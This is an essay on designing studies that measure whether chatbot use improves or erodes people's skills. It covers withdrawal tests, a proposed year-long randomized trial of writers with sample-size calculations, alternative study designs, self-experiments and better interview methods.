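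To find out whether AI improves people's work, researchers can randomly assign some people a chatbot and ask judges to rate the results without knowing who had one. They should also give the same tasks to the chatbot alone, because a high score for people with AI could be entirely due to the AI. Riva and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, mostly on older kinds of AI. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. In a newer evaluation of AI agents on occupational tasks, the most skilled quarter of workers beat the agent working alone in 74% of comparisons, and the least skilled quarter beat it in 27%. Part of that gap was inevitable, because the researchers used the same scores to rank workers by skill.

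Lasting ability calls for a delayed withdrawal test. Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, proposes one for people who use AI to check whether claims are true. They practise with AI, and a week or two later they judge new claims without it. The protocol separates two quantities:

$$\text{transfer effect} = \text{later unaided score after AI} - \text{later unaided score after the alternative}$$

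$$\text{availability effect} = \text{score now with AI} - \text{score now without AI}$$

People can do much better with AI than without it and still have learned a lot from it, so a large availability effect doesn't mean that anyone has lost a skill.

The size of the transfer effect depends on what practice with AI is compared with. In a hypothetical example from Trattner, people who practised with AI later get 70% of claims right on their own. People who practised without AI also get 70%, and people who spent the time on something unrelated get 60%. The transfer effect is therefore zero compared with practice without AI and 10 percentage points compared with no practice. A researcher who had only the first comparison might wrongly conclude that people learned nothing from practising with AI.

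Some published trials compare AI with a strong alternative. Riva and colleagues describe one in which 194 physics students learned more in less time from a specially designed AI tutor than from an active-learning class. Contractor and Reyes point out that such a trial compares AI only with that alternative, not with what students would ordinarily do, which for many is reading their notes.

Idea diversity is a property of groups, so researchers should randomly assign whole groups, such as advertising agencies or school classes, to have a chatbot or not. If only half the copywriters at an agency had a chatbot, the other half would hear its ideas in meetings, and a comparison between the two halves would miss part of the effect. But each agency would supply only one measurement of diversity, however many people work there. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of half a standard deviation,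 researchers would need about 63 agencies with the chatbot and 63 without.

The proposed study might find that AI does not make people's work more alike. In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, essays by students with AI access were no more alike than the control group's, with an average similarity of 0.79 in both groups. The researchers suggest that essay questions allow many good answers, whereas people looking for ideas may settle on the same AI suggestions. All the students had also received an introductory text on their topic, which may have made the essays so similar that AI could not make them much more alike.

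To check whether self-reports are accurate, researchers need participants' forecasts before the trial and their estimates after it, in the same units as the measurements. The questions that Contractor and Reyes asked students about their scores with and without AI access are a good model.

The study must also include answers from people who work without AI. People who solved logic problems with ChatGPT overestimated their scores, which Renstrom (2026) finds alarming in an essay for the radio station WBUR, but people without it overestimated theirs by as much. Someone who saw only the AI users' answers would conclude that AI made people overconfident about logic and, in the experiment by Maier and colleagues, underconfident about fractions.

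### A year-long trial

Suppose researchers want to know whether regular use of a chatbot makes professional writers better or worse at their work. They recruit about 2,600 people who write for a living and already use a chatbot on most working days. The advertisements call it a study of writing and don't mention AI. Before joining, volunteers learn that they may have to limit their AI use, and they agree to share their chat logs and to accept any of three conditions for a year:

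- Usual access: they use a chatbot however they like.
- Hint-first access: they use the same model, but it asks for their own attempt and responds with questions and hints before it will write anything for them.
- Reduced access: the researchers pay them to use chatbots on no more than one working day a week.

A group with no AI would give a clearer comparison, but few regular users would avoid AI for a year. The payment for reduced access shouldn't depend on how little AI people use, because that would tempt them to hide their use. A free subscription afterwards might also persuade people to stay in the study. When Cruces and colleagues offered their control group a look at the AI assistant after the experiment, 62% were interested.

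The hint-first group lets the study test whether the way people use AI matters. Comparing people who chose their own way of using it can't establish this. Trattner proposes a similar comparison between a chatbot that gives its verdict immediately and one that first shows the evidence and asks for the user's judgement. Some writers will find hints annoying and switch to an ordinary chatbot. Riva and colleagues describe an experiment in which deliberate obstacles reduced overreliance on an AI's recommendations but made people like the system less.

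Before they are randomly assigned to a group, all participants take a set of tests without AI. They write a short piece to a brief, list ideas, solve reasoning problems and look for planted errors in an AI-written document. They also rate their own creativity and reasoning, and predict how a year in each of the three groups would change their scores.

They take new versions of the tests after 3, 6 and 12 months, once without AI and once with it, on different days and in random order. All three groups use the same ordinary chatbot in the assisted tests, so a difference between the groups would show that some had become better at using it. The researchers also give the chatbot the same briefs to complete alone. To see how access affects everyday work, they collect one piece a month from each person, finished on a randomly chosen day. Judges rate all the writing without knowing who wrote it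 or when.

The final test has to distinguish a lost skill from the temporary difficulty of working without a familiar tool, which the immediate tests by Liu and colleagues couldn't do. In the year-long trial, everyone goes without AI for the last week. A random half take the test on the first day of that week, and the rest on the last day. If the usual-access group does worse only on the first day, its writers probably needed time to get used to working alone. If it does just as badly on the last day, a loss of skill is more likely, though a week may be too short for old habits to return.

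After each round of tests, the writers estimate their scores and what they would have scored in the other groups. They also try to recall how they rated themselves at the start. The answers show separately whether they misjudge AI's effect and whether they misremember their starting point.

Logs can show uses of AI that people don't report. In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, the logs showed that 29% of the students with AI access had asked ChatGPT to draft text, but only 17% said so a week later. Those who didn't mention it may have been embarrassed, or may not have counted a request for one sentence. Students were more accurate about asking for explanations (56% in the logs and 46% in their answers).

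The researchers publish their plan before they collect any data. The plan has one main outcome, the quality of unaided writing after 12 months, and one main comparison, usual access against reduced access. Choosing these in advance is necessary because three pairs of groups, three test dates and four kinds of test make 36 possible comparisons. If AI had no effect and the comparisons were independent, there would be an 84% chance that at least one would look statistically significant. A second main outcome, such as reasoning, would be reasonable, but the trial would need about a fifth more people to keep the risk of a false alarm the same.

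The main analysis is by intention-to-treat, so it keeps writers in their assigned group even if they ignore the request to use less AI. The result therefore describes what happens when an employer asks staff to use less AI, since some staff would also ignore the request.

### How many people the trial needs

For a comparison between two groups of equal size, the number of people needed in each is roughly

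$$n \approx \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{d^2} \approx \frac{15.7}{d^2}$$

where *d* is the smallest effect the researchers want to be able to detect. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size. An effect of 0.2 is a sensible target because the 14 earlier trials that Contractor and Reyes combined found an average gain of 0.19.

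An effect of 0.2 would appear smaller in the trial because the groups would differ only partly in their chatbot use. Perhaps 90% of the usual-access group and 30% of the reduced-access group would use chatbots regularly, a difference of 60 percentage points, so the measured effect would be 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. Adjusting for scores on the starting tests would recover much of the lost sensitivity. If those scores have a correlation of 0.6 with scores at the end, the adjustment removes 0.6² = 36% of the variation that would otherwise obscure the effect.

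| | Calculation | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of 0.2, and everyone does as asked | 15.7 / 0.2² | 392 |
| AI use differs by only 60 points | 15.7 / 0.12² | 1,090 |
| Researchers allow for starting scores | 1,090 × (1 − 0.6²) | 698 |
| A fifth of people drop out | 698 / 0.8 | 872 |

The trial therefore needs about 870 people in each group, or 2,600 in all. The most doubtful assumption is the 60-point difference in AI use. Contractor and Reyes achieved 66 points, but only for a single hour with staff watching the students. If AI use differed by only 40 points over the year, the trial would need about 1,960 people per group.

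Trattner warns against treating any such figure as a default and recommends simulating the whole trial, including how much the tasks vary. If all 2,600 people wrote a slogan for the same brand of coffee, the trial would give a precise answer, but only about coffee slogans. To show whether the result applies more widely, the trial would need more briefs rather than more people.

### What the results would mean

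With about 700 people per group at the end, the 95% confidence interval for the main comparison would extend about 0.08 standard deviations either way. The researchers should decide in advance which differences are too small to matter. They might choose anything between −0.12 and +0.12, which corresponds to an effect of 0.2 when AI use differs by 60 points. These are the possible conclusions about unaided writing, with a positive number meaning that the usual-access group did better:

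| Result | Example | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| The whole 95% interval is above zero | +0.12 (+0.04 to +0.20) | Benefit |
| The whole 95% interval is below zero | −0.12 (−0.20 to −0.04) | Harm |
| The whole 90% interval is between −0.12 and +0.12 | +0.02 (−0.05 to +0.09) | Neither, or too little to matter |
| Anything else | +0.06 (−0.02 to +0.14) | Undecided |

The third row uses a 90% interval because, by convention, researchers test the upper and lower limits separately, each at the 5% level. A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that AI has no effect, because the trial may have been too small. If AI had no effect, this trial would have about a 75% chance of showing that.

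"Harm" here would mean that the usual-access group had become worse writers than they would have been with more practice on their own, which the reduced-access group would get four days a week. The usual-access group might still be better writers than they were a year earlier.

The assisted tests and monthly work samples would show whether usual access to a chatbot improves everyday work. If it improved both everyday work and unaided writing, users who said that AI had made them better writers would be right, on average, about both their work and their own ability. If it improved everyday work but left unaided writing unchanged, they would be right only about their work. Trattner calls the equivalent result in fact-checking "verification on loan". If everyday work improved but unaided writing got worse, employers and writers would have different interests, because the employer would get better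 copy as long as the chatbot was available, while the writer would be less able to work without one.

The hint-first group could show whether that trade-off is avoidable. Riva and colleagues predict that help that preserves people's own effort will produce more lasting learning than ready-made answers, and at least as much as working without AI. The trial would support this if the hint-first group wrote better unaided than the usual-access group and fell no more than 0.12 behind the reduced-access group. But the reduced-access group would still use some AI, so the trial couldn't test the comparison with working without it.

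The study should separately compare the self-reports with the measured effect. If the usual-access group thought AI had raised their unaided scores by 10 points and the measured effect was 2, they overestimated the benefit on average, even though AI did help. If they thought it had done nothing and the effect was −5, they failed to notice that AI had lowered their scores.

### People who will not give up AI

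The writers who depend most on chatbots would probably refuse to join the trial, as some developers refused to join METR's second trial. One developer who did join compared working the old way to "trying to get across the city walking" after getting used to Uber.

An encouragement design asks less of people. Researchers offer a random half of them a reason to change their AI use, such as a small reward for writing first drafts alone, and everyone remains free to do as they like. Suppose 30% of those with the offer start writing their own drafts, compared with 10% of the others, who would have done so anyway. A year later, the first group averages 51 points on an unaided test and the second 50. If the offer affected scores only by changing how people used AI, the 20% whose behaviour it changed must account for the whole difference:

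$$\frac{51 - 50}{0.30 - 0.10} = 5 \text{ points each, on average}$$

This calculation also assumes that the offer didn't lead anyone to use AI more. The assumption that the offer affected results only through AI use is harder to defend, because a reward for drafting without AI might also make people take their writing more seriously. The 5-point estimate applies only to people whom a small reward can persuade, so it is weak evidence about the most dependent users. Encouragement designs also need large samples. Because the offer changes the behaviour of only a fifth of people, researchers need 25 times as many participants as they would if everyone did as asked. For an effect of 0.2, that is about 9,800 per group before adjusting for starting scores.

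In a staggered rollout, everyone gets a new tool, but at randomly assigned times, and nobody has to give anything up. For example, a company could introduce the hint-first chatbot at a quarter of its offices in January and at another quarter in each of April, July and October. Researchers could compare offices that had the chatbot with offices still waiting for it. The longest comparison would cover nine months, because no control group would be left after October. The design also measures only what the new tool adds to whatever people were using before.

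Random timing is important because people who choose when to start may differ in other ways. The study of Chinese secondary-school students who did their homework with AI has this problem. Trattner reports that Strömberg and colleagues followed 26,811 of them for 30 months and found that homework marks rose, and closed-book exam marks fell, after students took up AI. This is some of the best evidence on long-term use, but it relies on the assumption that, without AI, early starters' marks would have changed in the same way as those of students who hadn't yet started. A student might turn to AI because she has begun to fall behind, in which case her exam marks would have dropped even without it.

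Some researchers study chat logs that users volunteer, which avoids asking people to change anything. But these users aren't typical. *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being* compares users of Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, who did and didn't donate their chat histories. The 237 donors had been using the service for longer, told chatbots more about themselves and had lower well-being. Single people had about 50% higher odds of donating than people in relationships. The paper contradicts itself on whether donors used chatbots more or less intensively, which is a serious gap for anyone studying the effects of heavy use.

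The researchers corrected for these differences with a statistical model of who donates, but such a model can adjust only for characteristics they recorded. If copywriters who let ChatGPT write everything are ashamed to share their logs, a donated collection will make AI use look more collaborative than it is, and adjusting for age and relationship status won't reveal this. In the year-long trial, people agree to share their logs before they know which group they are in. Those who agree may still be unusual, but they are equally unusual in all three groups, so the comparison between groups is still fair.

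### Testing one person's claim

Even a perfect trial wouldn't show whether the copywriter is right about herself. Suppose three people without AI score 40, 50 and 60 on a test, and three similar people with AI score 50, 60 and 70. The average effect is 10 points. AI may have raised everyone's score by 10, or it may have raised one person's from 40 to 70 and left the other two at 50 and 60. Both would produce the same scores, so the researcher couldn't tell from them which had happened.

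Whether the trial found a benefit or harm, the copywriter might be an exception. Results for people like her, such as writers with 20 years' experience, would allow a better guess about her, but they would still be averages, and members of the group could differ.

She can test part of her claim by running a trial on herself. She writes "AI" on three cards and "alone" on three others, then shuffles them. For each of her next six briefs, she draws a card to decide whether to write the slogan with AI or alone. A colleague who doesn't know which slogans involved AI then rates all six. The three AI cards can fall among the six briefs in 20 ways, so if AI makes no difference, there is a 1 in 20 chance that the three AI slogans will get the three highest ratings.

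With six briefs, she could detect only a very consistent effect. With 40, half of them done with AI, she could estimate the average difference to within about one point on a nine-point scale, if her ratings typically vary by about 1.5 points from one slogan to the next. That would be enough to detect a large improvement but not a small one. The developers in the trial by Becker and colleagues did something similar, but each completed only about 15 tasks. The researchers had to combine everyone's tasks to get a useful answer, and no individual developer can tell from the result whether AI slowed them down.

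The copywriter can also test her own judgement by rating each slogan before she sees her colleague's rating. She may find that she prefers the slogans she wrote with AI but her colleague doesn't.

This method works only for immediate effects. As in the developers' trial, a lasting gain would raise both sets of results and leave the difference between them unchanged. A lasting loss could look like a benefit. Suppose her slogans average 7 with AI and 6 without it in January, and 7 and 5 in December. The gap has doubled only because her work without AI has become worse, but she might conclude that the chatbot has become more useful to her.

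The ratings also don't show why her unaided slogans scored worse. She may be tired of the job, or her colleague may have become stricter, and better AI models may have offset the effect on the slogans she wrote with AI. She could alternate longer periods, such as two months with AI and two without, but a year would allow only three of each, and what she gained or lost in one period could carry over into the next.

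### Better interviews

Most people will never join a trial, so researchers will continue to rely on interviews. A few changes would make the answers more informative.

Interviewers should record a baseline instead of asking people to remember one. At the first interview, the copywriter rates her own creativity, describes how she works and writes a slogan without AI. A year later, she does the same before seeing her earlier answers. It is too late to find out how she worked before ChatGPT, but this record would show how she changes from now on.

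Questions about particular occasions are better than questions about AI in general. An interviewer could ask a user about the last three times she used a chatbot, so that she doesn't choose the three best. She could open each chat and explain what she had in mind before she typed anything, which suggestions she rejected and where the final wording came from. Her answers would show whether being "more creative" meant developing her own ideas or picking from the chatbot's list.

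Samples of work would let other people judge whether it had improved. If the copywriter chose them herself, she might bring her dullest slogans from three years ago and her best from this month. A rule such as taking the first piece she finished every March and September would prevent that. Judges who don't know the dates could then say whether her work had improved. Any improvement might still come from experience or from a better chatbot.

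The study should also balance the order and wording of its questions, which Anthropic's interviews did not do. An interviewer could ask everyone, in matching words, what AI has already improved and what it has already made worse, and randomize which question comes first. If 12% of people asked about harm first report that their thinking has suffered, compared with 8% of those asked about it second, the 4-point difference is an estimate of how much the order matters.

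Asking people whether they liked the interview can't replace these checks. After Anthropic's first study, 97% of participants agreed that the conversation had captured their thoughts well. That is good evidence that Claude understood their beliefs about AI, but they could have given the same answer if those beliefs were wrong.
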